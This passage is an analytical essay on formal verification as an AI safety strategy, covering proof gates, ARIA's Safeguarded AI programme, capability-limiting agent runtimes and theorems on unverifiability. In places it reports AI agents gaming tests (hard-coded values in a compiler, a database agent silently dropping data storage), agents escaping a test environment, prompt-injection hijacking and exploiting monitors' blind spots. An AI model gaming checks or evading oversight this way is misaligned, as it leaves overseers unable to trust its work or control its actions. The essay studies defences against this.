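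Omohundro attributes the shortage of examples to cost. Without a determined attacker, testing finds most of the errors that matter, and programmers can fix the rest later. Chip makers use formal methods much more because they can't easily repair a chip after selling it. If AI makes proofs cheap and attackers more capable, formal methods become more worthwhile for software too. Dickson accepts that AI will help to find proofs, but sees little sign that it will supply the models and measurements, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. He thinks this would take a superintelligence, which would arrive too late. AI has since become far better at proving theorems, as Omohundro expected. This supports his case for software but doesn't resolve Dickson's doubt about biology.

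### From properties to reality

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. He says about a million developers use it. He told his audience that he quite likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but he declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* because he disagreed with many of its central claims.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated* he distinguishes four levels. The clamp function, which limited a motor's speed, has all of them:

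- A property is something that should always or never be true, such as that the result stays between lo and hi.
- The specification describes what the program does: it returns the number in the range closest to x.
- The implementation is the code.
- Reality is the motor.

Formal verification can close only the gap between specification and implementation, not the gaps left by other steps. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal methods for AI safety, made the same point in October 2025 in *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*.

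Hatfield-Dodds then considers proofs about the network itself. Even a small language model has a few billion learned numbers, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those numbers as ordinary real numbers would simplify the task but make the conclusions irrelevant, because computers round their results. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

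Omohundro agreed that proofs about large networks of the kind behind today's language models are unlikely to be practical. His plan instead puts a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world, which lets an action through only if it comes with a proof that it meets the specification. The two sides still disagree about whether AI systems that have to supply such proofs could compete with those that don't.

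The gatekeeper still needs a model of the effects of actions, and Hatfield-Dodds's best-known objection is that a world model only moves the problem. Instead of convincing him that the AI system is safe, advocates now have to convince him that the model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

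Moving a problem elsewhere can help if it becomes easier to solve there, as it did for the car's brakes but not for the pedestrian at the crossing. A sound over-approximation is a model that allows for everything people might do, but it is hard to build one that still lets useful actions pass the check.

In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another noted that Ammann's essay says guaranteed safe AI is meant for systems that may be able to exploit human psychology, and asked how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. This disagreement is factual, and narrowing the claim avoids it only for tasks in which the AI system's output never reaches a person unchecked.

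Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that the world could stick to AI systems that only answer questions or write verified software. Somebody would soon turn such a tool into an agent by asking it in a loop for the best next action, as commands for a robot. Omohundro agrees that this is easy to do and sees it as a reason to put the checks in the infrastructure that carries out the commands.

### Who verifies the verifier?

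A proof checker is itself a program and could be wrong. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that people can trust a proof only as far as they trust whatever checked it. A second verifier can check the first, but then the second needs checking, and so on without end. More checking makes an error less likely but never rules it out, and it helps less if the verifiers share a weakness, such as the same faulty chip. The last verifier in the chain is typically a person, and nobody knows how to verify a person's reasoning. A verifier that checks itself does not solve the problem, since an error could lead it to approve itself, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own correctness.

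*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the argument to AI systems that supervise other AI systems. According to the paper, the same obstacle recurs at every level of supervision: no general procedure can decide whether an AI system that modifies itself will stay safe. An equally capable supervisor is as hard to verify as the system it supervises, and a weaker one, such as a person or a smaller model, has blind spots that the system can exploit.

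That is a serious problem for anyone who plans to use one powerful AI system to verify another. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan instead leaves the final check to a short proof checker, which doesn't have to predict what an AI system will do. Omohundro cites the proof system Metamath, which has a 350-line Python checker that can check about 40,000 theorems in a few seconds.

The regress leaves a small doubt about those few hundred lines of code, the computer that runs them and the people who read the theorem. The same doubt applies to all of mathematics, and Yampolskiy cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors. The disagreement is therefore about how much a "guarantee" claims. Yampolskiy is right that nobody can have absolute certainty, but the regress is no objection to a guarantee that leaves those lines as the only software to doubt. He himself wrote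 that, ideally, every generation of a self-improving system would produce a proof of its safety for outsiders to examine.

### A bet on a lock

In August 2024, Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published the essay *Provably Safe AI*. It lists fourteen projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try it or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

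Hatfield-Dodds wins unless, by the end of 2026, a lock has a formally verified design whose proof rules out mechanical picking, the design allows at least a thousand different secure keys, and at least three consistent physical copies exist. If a lock meets these requirements, experts who have seen the design can try to pick it. Goldhaber wins if credible attempts have failed by the end of 2027, and loses if one succeeds.

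The lock is a good test because it needs a specification, a physical model and a manufactured object, and because people will attack it. Even the specification is tricky. One reader asked whether an electronic key with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro said he would want a design that resisted such a device too, by separating the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks whether it is correct.

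At those stakes Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had, but he did not concede. If Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of this month because nobody built a lock, that will be stronger evidence about how much effort went into such projects than about whether a proof is possible. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not predicting that they would.

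Omohundro has hardly changed his position on the main question. In early 2025 he responded to Hatfield-Dodds's title by calling formal methods underrated, and insisted that any approach that works against powerful AI must use them. But his stated aim, making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, is more modest than the 2023 paper's. Dickson expects verified code to be worthwhile for systems such as power plants and water treatment.

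Dougherty's *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* also argues for applying formal methods to infrastructure. It recalls a researcher on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely without trusting them, who said "my survival plan routes through SSH a lot" and asked Dougherty to make sure SSH wasn't broken. SSH is software for logging in to remote computers, and a proof about it doesn't require modeling viruses or voters.

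## The case for proving the software around AI, not the AI

Administrators use SSH to control most of the world's servers, and a single bug in the program that answers SSH connections can give an attacker full control of millions of machines. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the British research agency ARIA, gives a formally verified version of that program as an example of what the agency would fund. Supporters of this kind of work would prove properties of the operating systems, cryptography, network filters and permission rules that AI systems run on and could attack, rather than properties of the neural networks themselves.

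ARIA's sketch of a specification for SSH shows the appeal of verifying the software around AI, because none of its conditions requires a definition of harm. The program must either process bytes from the network as the published standard requires or reject them. Malformed input must never corrupt memory, and a session may open only after an authorised user has logged in.

### Cheaper attacks and cheaper proofs

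One reason to start with the software around AI is that attackers can use AI to find its vulnerabilities. ARIA reports that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Claude Mythos Preview found one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix vulnerabilities, but Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, calls this a cat-and-mouse game in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Better bug-finding helps both sides about equally, and defenders need time to install each fix on old systems that can't easily stop running.

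Attackers can keep an advantage even when defenders have equally good tools, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a program has 200 exploitable flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 95% of them, independently. Defenders fix 190, and attackers will probably find nine or ten of the ten that remain. With N flaws and a detection rate of f, attackers find about N × f × (1 − f) flaws that defenders missed. For 200 flaws, this number falls below one only when f passes about 99.5%. Two sides running the same model would tend to find the same flaws, which would make patching more effective than in this calculation, but one missed flaw can still be enough for an attack.

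A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, including those that nobody has found. ARIA limits this claim to "pure cyber", its term for attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. In such an attack, the attacker finds an input that drives the code into a state its designers didn't intend. If a proof rules out those states for every input, attackers have to look for errors in the specification or the proof's assumptions instead. ARIA's main precedent is HACMS, a programme run by the US military research agency DARPA from 2012 to 2017. Its teams built formally verified flight-control software, including for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

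Such proofs have been rare because they take so much work. CompCert, a verified compiler for the C language, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. ARIA expects AI to do most of this work and a small proof checker to check the results, so that no one has to trust the AI. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. ARIA also wants proofs about the checkers, because AI systems searching for proofs may find flaws in the checker.

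Even complete success would leave a lot of cybercrime untouched, because pure cyber excludes phishing, badly configured systems, supply-chain tampering and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, and hopes that success would let defenders concentrate on the rest. Specifications also get less precise below the level of source code, where attackers can target the compiled program or the processor. Manufacturers typically describe a processor's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and some ambiguities are discovered only when two chips behave differently.

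### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with a more ambitious aim. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within agreed limits. For an electricity grid, for example, AI would help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and set an acceptable risk of a blackout. Developers would then train a neural network to run the grid, using methods that made the network easier to verify, and AI would search for a proof that the network kept the risk below the limit. A formally verified proof checker would check the proof.

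Each of the programme's three parts was meant to refute a sceptical claim. The modelling tools were meant to answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Machine-learning research would show that a provably safe system could perform well enough to compete, and industry trials would show that organisations would use one.

Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they could rationally agree to that restriction if the research took less than 15 years and meanwhile produced more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI. He estimated that people expected 30 years and 3%, and that a successful programme could change those expectations to 13 years and 6%.

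The main machine-learning project never started because ARIA stopped the competition for its single £18 million grant, which had an application deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought many of the abilities the grant would pay for would soon arrive anyway. He already expected to reject every applicant when ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately.

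ARIA moved the money to the modelling and proof tools and extended them from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly use the internet instead of dedicated wires. ARIA later cancelled a planned funding round for AI that controls physical systems and made cybersecurity the focus of its applied work.

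Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, also says that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. If anyone can obtain a dangerous model without a gatekeeper, showing companies a safer way to deploy AI does less to protect people, so stronger infrastructure becomes more important.

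After almost three years in charge, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and handed leadership to Ammann, who had helped run it from the start. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents this as routine, since programme directors typically serve three years with a possible two-year extension. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026.

ARIA cancelled the work that would have tested a gatekeeper most directly, so the pivot doesn't show that one can't work. The claims that a provably safe system couldn't compete and that nobody would adopt one remain largely untested. But the pivot counts against the strategy, which depended on years of research and on governments and companies agreeing to wait for the results. Dalrymple's model assumed that another ten years of research would be needed even if the programme succeeded.

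ARIA also kept much of the original plan. Its *Funded projects* page still lists active theoretical work on world models, specifications and certificates for AI agents. The first round of industrial projects continues to its scheduled end, including one whose team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains. Ammann's thesis includes a later return to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve.

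The eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million and face a more direct test. Under the call for proposals, each team works in eight-week cycles. The team spends six weeks building a component and proving its security properties while independent attackers watch. The attackers then have a week to try to break it, and the team spends the last week studying their report and choosing its next target. The work runs until the end of November 2027.

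### A verified software stack

Leo de Moura, who created Lean, reaches a similar conclusion, though he is mainly concerned about AI writing software rather than attacking it, which is ARIA's main concern. In February 2026 he noted that AI was generating 25–30% of new code at Google and Microsoft. Anthropic had used a team of AI agents to write a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks, for under $20,000. It could compile the Linux operating system, but nobody had proved it correct, and de Moura says it contained hard-coded values to satisfy the tests.

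People can't carefully review code as fast as AI produces it, and review was unreliable even before AI. Heartbleed, a bug in the OpenSSL cryptography library that exposed the private communications of millions of users, survived two years of code review. De Moura also worries that someone could corrupt a model's training data to plant subtle weaknesses in the programs it writes, choosing ones that the usual tests miss. If people set the specification independently of the model, a proof that the program meets it rules out any violation, accidental or deliberate.

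De Moura therefore wants to rebuild critical software layer by layer, starting with cryptography, basic libraries, storage, the code that reads incoming messages, and compilers. For SQLite, a database in every smartphone, a proof would show that a crash while saving can't corrupt the data. The specification can itself be a slow, obviously correct program written by an engineer and an AI system. The AI then writes a fast version, and a proof shows that the two are equivalent. He also wants the proof checker to be open source and independent of the companies selling the AI, because a company that supplied both would have a conflict of interest.

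The project that rewrote the zlib compression library in Lean suggests that proofs needn't make software slow. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly changed the code to make it faster, with the proof checked after each change. The Lean version compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, versus 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, although other libraries were faster and the Lean version used more memory.

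Lorica also mentions a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly dropping the requirement to store data, and the result passed the tests. A proof would have prevented this only if the specification required the database to keep its data. De Moura makes a strong case that testing and review won't keep up with AI-written code, but his plan moves much of the work to writing specifications, which people will have to do carefully for every layer.

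### What an agent can still do

The main objection to this position is that an unproved agent can do harm with proved tools. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its email and customer records, and the operating system, encryption and login software are all formally verified. The agent could still email the customer list to a competitor from its own account, over an encrypted connection, without violating any of the software's specifications. Hatfield-Dodds's point about calling a tool in a loop applies here too, even if every tool is verified.

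Defenders of the approach can reply that limits on access are also easy to specify. One of ARIA's example projects is a runtime (the software in which an agent runs) that gives each agent unforgeable tokens granting access to particular files, tools and network addresses. An agent can pass on a token, or a more limited version of it, but can't create new authority. The runtime is designed for cases where an attacker takes over the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. The goal is to prove that even then the agent can act only with "the authority it already holds".

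For example, an agent that pays invoices might hold a token for at most 20 payments a day, each of up to £500, to approved suppliers. If engineers prove that the runtime enforces these limits, the agent can't spend more than £10,000 a day, even if it makes mistakes or follows an attacker's orders. The proof doesn't require any understanding of the neural network. The specification does have to make an agent and its copies share one allowance. If the limit applied to each copy separately, an agent that started 50 copies of itself could spend another £500,000 a day through them.

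Formally verified isolation would also make it harder for AI agents to escape, and could prevent failures like the one that let agents out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026.

The agent could still waste the full £10,000 on things nobody ordered. An agent that maintains servers may need permission to delete files, and one that writes to customers can mislead them. Limiting access guarantees less when an agent needs more of it to be useful. It is also much easier to limit payments than the harm an email can do.

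Checks on individual actions could narrow the gap. In another of ARIA's examples, a proof would show that every message and tool call from an AI system must pass through a fixed series of checks. ARIA calls this guarantee structural. It establishes that each check takes place, but not that a filter for harmful messages classifies them correctly. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) proposes allowing an action only after formal verification that it is safe. That could work for a rule against sending confidential files outside the company, as long as somebody has labelled the files correctly and the agent can't paraphrase their contents. A rule against misleading customers would again raise the difficulty of defining harm.

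An agent might also persuade an administrator to give it more access, and ARIA's definition of pure cyber excludes such social engineering. These limits also don't apply to a model that attackers run on their own computers. Verified software can protect its users against that model's technical attacks, but it can't stop the model from giving attackers advice on making a weapon.

Ammann also acknowledges that the approach doesn't remove the need for AI alignment. People don't have to blindly trust the AI systems that write proofs, but the usefulness of those systems still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Ammann leaves open whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people have to rely more on the specifications and assumptions being right, and Ammann wants AI to help people write those too. A model that couldn't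 get a false proof past the checker might still persuade its users to accept a specification that is too weak.

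## Why checking a proof is easier than finding one, and where that stops

People can use proofs from an AI system they don't trust because checking a proof takes far less work than finding one. A proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Suppose a prover has ten possible moves at every step and the shortest proof has 30 steps. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all. A checker given the right sequence only has to check 30 steps. Doubling the length of the proof roughly doubles the checker's work but raises the number of sequences to 10⁶⁰.

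In practice, provers narrow the search. A prover that could narrow each choice to the two best moves would have only about a billion sequences to try. Mathematicians pick out promising moves from experience, and AI systems have become much better at it. The checker doesn't need this skill, so it can stay short and simple however capable the provers become.

Checking time is only roughly proportional to the proof's length, because some steps take longer to check than others. In Lean, for example, a single step can require the kernel to do a long calculation.

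### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed to have a proof around 1637, but the first correct one was published by Andrew Wiles in 1995. Checking proofs is also slow when people do it. A prize offered in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Wiles presented a proof in 1993, and two months after mathematicians began checking it, a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to repair.

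A computer can now check proofs. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof in Lean in 11 days. They generated about six billion tokens (word fragments) to produce 13 million lines of proof, or roughly 460 tokens per finished line. The proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. The agents succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which records how the theorems depend on one another so that many agents can work at once.

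Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, checked the result. His own computer ran out of memory, according to his blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. The proof passed, but it took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, according to *FLT* (Xena, 2026). Anthropic puts the proof at a little over five times Mathlib's length, so each line took on average three or four times as long as a line of Mathlib. The proof's division into many short files may explain some of the difference. Ullrich (2026), one of Lean's developers, counted 60,475 files in the proof, against 8,312 in Mathlib, with a typical file a third as long.

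Checking this proof took a powerful computer, but nobody had to read 13 million lines. Buzzard could confirm the result without trusting Claude, and a separate tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matched the one already in Mathlib.

In those 11 days, Claude followed a published account of Wiles's argument from 1995. It didn't have to find a proof, which had taken mathematicians more than 350 years. The project shows that AI can translate a very long known argument into steps that a machine can check. This is getting easier. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of the theorem using general tools and a shared database.

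Buzzard's memory problem also matters for plans to check a proof before every important action. A valid proof can still be too big for the computer that has to check it, and a car's computer could not have checked this one in time to decide whether to brake.

### When no short proof exists

A checker is useful only if someone can give it a proof of manageable length, and some true claims may have no such proof. Suppose a program reads n bits of input. One harmful input is enough to prove that the program can do harm, because anyone can run the program on that input and see the result. No single input can prove that the program never does harm. The obvious proof of that is a record of all 2ⁿ runs, which is about 10³⁰ runs for an input of only 100 bits.

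Computer scientists describe this with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" does. "Does some input cause harm?" is in NP, at least for programs that run quickly. "Is the program harmless on every input?" is then in coNP, because a harmful input is a short certificate that the answer is no. If NP ≠ coNP, as is widely conjectured, then in any proof system some true claims of the form "no input does this" have only extremely long proofs.

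In some simple proof systems, certain true statements are known to have no short proof. One such statement is that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit into n holes without two of them sharing. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that the shortest proof of this fact in resolution, a system many automated solvers rely on, grows exponentially with n. A proof that uses counting takes one line, so the length of a proof depends on the proof system as well as on the claim.

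How hard it is to prove a program correct also depends on how the program is built. The proof for clamp needed only three cases because the code sorts all its inputs into three groups and treats every input in a group the same way. Programmers who plan for a proof can organise their code like this. Nobody organises the numbers inside a trained neural network, so proving things about networks is harder.

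*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that the difficulty is fatal. It states that verifying an AI system's safety is coNP-complete (as hard as any problem in coNP), even when some error is acceptable. It assumes that the system's architecture can represent any yes-or-no function on a given set of inputs, and that the verifier must handle the worst case. Hardness is unsurprising under such assumptions, because the architecture can encode very difficult logic puzzles. But the result applies to methods that must work for every system the architecture can represent, whereas a developer needs a proof about only one system and can choose which one to build.

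Yao also argues that safe systems have "measure zero", so a system picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. Almost no random string of characters is a correct sorting program either, but programmers routinely write correct ones because they don't pick them at random. Yao's conclusion that perfectly safe machine learning is logically impossible needs much more support than these two results provide.

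The advantage of checking over finding also disappears if the code comes without a proof. Suppose a sound verifier receives only a program and a specification, and reports that the program meets the specification. A log of everything the verifier did is a proof of that claim, about as long as the verifier's run. So if every proof is long, the verifier can't be fast. Even if a short proof exists, the verifier still has to search for it.

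The author of a program is usually in a better position to do this search. A person or AI system that writes a loop probably has a reason to expect it to work, and that reason is often the start of a proof. The author can also change the code if the proof gets stuck. Proof-carrying code takes advantage of this by leaving the search to the producer.

### Rice's theorem and the proof gate

The best-known obstacle to verifying programs is a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. **For any non-trivial property of what programs compute, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.** "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others don't. The theorem applies to a program's behaviour, not the text of its code, so a computer can still easily decide whether a program is shorter than 100 lines.

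Rice's theorem follows from an earlier result by Turing, that no algorithm can decide for every program and input whether the program eventually stops. To see the connection, take any program M and any input w, and put them inside another program:

```
def suspicious(y):
    simulate M on w
    delete_all_files()
```

The program deletes the files if M stops on w. Otherwise, it never reaches its last line and is harmless. An algorithm that could always determine whether a program will delete files could therefore determine whether M stops on w. Since M and w could be anything, this would contradict Turing's result. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives the general version of this argument, which applies to any non-trivial property.

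The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, but they have too many possible states for an exhaustive search to be practical.

A proof gate runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof that the program is safe. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a gate, because the gate only has to decide whether a given text is a valid proof, which is easier than deciding whether the program is safe. It can check the steps one at a time until it reaches the end or finds a mistake. The gate rejects any program without a valid proof, even if the program is safe. For example, `suspicious` might be harmless, but it would still need a proof that M never stops.

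But a gate has to reject some safe programs. This follows from Rice's theorem. Suppose that every program that never deletes files had a proof of this fact. An algorithm could then take any program and alternate between listing all possible proofs in order of length, looking for one that the program is safe, and running the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer, looking for a deletion. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, so the algorithm could decide whether any given program ever deletes files, which is impossible by Rice's theorem. So for any sound proof system, some safe programs have no proof and can never get through the gate.

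In practice, probably few of the safe programs that the gate rejects have no proof at all. More often, a proof exists but nobody has found it, or it is too long for the gate's time and memory limits. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* identifies this last case as the drawback of proof-carrying code, since a system can't take a legitimate, safe action if the proof exceeds the permitted complexity.

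A producer can often get around a refusal by rewriting the program. If nobody can prove that a loop ends, a counter that stops it after a million rounds makes the proof easy, though the loop may then stop before it has finished its work. Necula and Lee's packet filters could add a line that checks a memory access before making it. Changes like these make a program somewhat slower or less useful. The loss is greater where refusing is itself dangerous, as it would be if a gate held up an emergency manoeuvre. How much would be lost by using a gate across everything people want from powerful AI is a practical question that Rice's theorem doesn't settle.

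### Can one system be safe, trusted and general?

Several recent papers use Gödel's, Turing's and Rice's theorems to argue that safe and highly capable AI faces a mathematical limit. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They define them as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
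- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an AGI if, whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

Their proof uses a program that does the opposite of what the AI system predicts. In its simplest form, for an AI system A that always gives an answer, the program looks like this:

```
def contrary():
    if A(contrary) == "always stops":
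        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

If A answered "always stops", the program would run forever and the answer would be false, so a safe system can't give it. Without that answer, the program goes to its last line and stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and know that the program stops, but A can't give that answer. A fails on a problem that people can provably solve, so by Panigrahy and Sharan's definition it isn't an AGI.

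Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding routes through a network of points. In a version with a time limit, for any number of steps T there is a program with a short proof that it doesn't stop within T steps, yet A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps. The theorem therefore can't be dismissed just because real computers are finite. They also allow A to give probabilities that may be off by up to 0.25. Even then, if A always finishes, there is a program that provably stops at least 99% of the time but on which A never gives an answer.

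The proof is correct, but it uses "safe" in an unusual sense. A system that gave accurate instructions for making a nerve agent would count as safe, while a harmless chatbot that got a date wrong would not. The theorem is about what a truthful system can say, and it doesn't show that a capable system must cause harm.

The theorem also requires one system to have all three properties, but the main proposals don't require this. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, people trust the proof checker, which has no general intelligence, rather than the AI system that finds the proofs. The theorem does apply to the checker, so the checker will fail to approve some programs that people can see are fine.

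The specific knowledge A lacks is that it never makes a false claim, which is a premise of the short proof that `contrary` stops. If engineers give A this premise as an extra axiom, they have built a new system, and somebody can write a new `contrary` for it. Panigrahy and Sharan make this point, and they also say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior in general. People would have the same trouble with a program that did the opposite of whatever they predicted.

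In the general version of the proof, the program receives a second program and a record of A approving it, checks the record, runs the second program and changes its output. A proof gate does something very similar. Suppose a gate requires a proof that each program always stops. The software that checks those proofs and runs whatever passes could not pass the gate itself, because no proof in the same system can show that it always stops. Somebody has to verify that software in a stronger system or include it in the trusted base. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that programs that call an AI system on themselves may not be far-fetched once AI is in general use. Software that checks other software is a plausible place to find them.

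### Systems that change themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a paper from June 2026, sets a higher standard for verifiers. It defines a safety property as a set of input-output functions that count as safe. A verifier must be infallible (it never makes a mistake), complete (it reaches a verdict on every system) and tractable (it does so in a reasonable time). The paper proves that no verifier can meet all three requirements for general AI systems.

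By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program with unlimited memory has a given nontrivial property of behavior. For a single finite machine, an exhaustive search can settle the question but can take too long. By a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can decide for every specification whether it holds on finite machines of all sizes. Proofs about particular programs are still possible. A proof gate can be fast and never accept an incorrect program because it is allowed to reject some correct ones.

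The paper's more original theorem is about AI systems that modify themselves. The paper represents modification as a function Φ that turns each program x into its successor, Φ(x), and proves that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The proof treats this match in safety as a property of x's behaviour and applies Rice's theorem to it. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

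Two assumptions limit what this theorem covers. First, for Rice's theorem to apply, the successor's behaviour must depend only on what x computes, not on how its code is written. Real systems would edit their code or their learned numbers, so two programs that behave identically could have successors that don't. Second, and more important, Φ must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. This never happens if a gate installs a new version only with a valid proof that it is safe, and otherwise keeps the old one. According to the paper, the theorem may not apply to a system that can modify itself only in a few permitted ways, though this restriction would limit its ability to improve.

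The conclusion about unchanging systems is therefore too strong. A motor controller might retrain its neural network every night and pass the network's output through a fixed clamp function. Its behaviour could change every day for years, but one proof about the clamp would still provide the modest guarantee that the speed setting stays within its limits, provided that retraining can't alter the clamp.

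The paper also proves that a verifier that checks outputs for only a finite set of inputs can always be fooled. A program can give safe outputs for the inputs in the set and unsafe outputs for all others. If the set grows, the next version of the program can adapt to it and pass every time. This is a good argument against relying on tests, even for a system that passes all of them after every update. The argument doesn't apply to a proof checker, which works from the code and can cover inputs that nobody has tried.

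The paper's most useful point about proof gates concerns delay. A self-modifying system must either wait while the gate checks each new version or act for a while without a guarantee. The paper therefore says that proof-carrying code gives up availability. The delay hardly matters for proofs as small as those for Necula and Lee's packet filters, but with a proof the size of the Fermat one, it could be long enough that a company would be tempted not to wait.

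### Building from proved parts

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) also start from Rice's theorem, but take it as an argument for provable safety. They assume somebody has written a judge, a program that reads an AI model's input and output and returns true if the output is acceptable. A model is aligned if the judge returns true for every input. No verifier can decide this for arbitrary models, because somebody could build a model that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts.

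The word "arbitrary" matters because, as Melo and colleagues point out, developers can build systems from a finite set of components they have proved aligned, using operations they have proved preserve alignment. Every system built this way is aligned, and there are infinitely many of them. The paper explicitly supports Tegmark and Omohundro's view that developers should build safety in from the start instead of trying to establish it afterwards.

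This depends on finding operations that preserve the property when they combine programs, which can be difficult. For example, two programs that each reveal only half of a password can together reveal all of it. Some properties are easy to preserve (programs that always stop will still stop when run one after another), but many that people care about are not.

Melo and colleagues emphasize stopping. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, a verifier could run it on all 2ᴸ inputs and have the judge check each output. This makes the question decidable, though Melo and colleagues accept that the search is intractable. An AI agent that calls a network in a loop may never stop, so they would add a counter that forces it to. They also propose a reward that falls as time passes, which is weaker because it encourages the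 agent to stop but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The title of Melo and colleagues' paper overstates what this achieves. Knowing that a program always stops doesn't make its other properties decidable unless the length of its inputs is also limited. For example, a program could read a number n, simulate another program, M, for n steps and report whether M has stopped. The first program always finishes, but deciding whether it ever reports "yes" means deciding whether M ever stops, which is the halting problem. Even when both conditions hold, a decidable question may be far too hard to answer. The paper gives 2⁸⁰ as an example of a tractable bound, but a computer that checked a billion cases per second would need about 38 million years to check that many.

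*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* replies that stopping settles the question only for one fixed, finite system, and that an AI system that modifies itself may become a different one. This is a fair objection to exhaustive checking, but it has less force against building from proved parts, because developers could require every modification to use the same parts and operations.

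Melo and colleagues' most practical suggestion avoids the search. The judge checks each output as the model produces it, and if it rejects one, the system returns a substitute that the judge is known to accept. As long as the model and the judge always stop, the whole system is aligned by construction, even if nobody understands the model. The system again loses some usefulness, since the substitute may not be a good answer.

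In the paper's example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. The raw network can return 1.3, so a function clips its output to the range from 0 to 1. This guarantees that every output is a possible probability, but the network can still give a picture of a dog 0.99, and the judge would have to recognise cats to rule that out.

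## Whether neural networks can be verified directly

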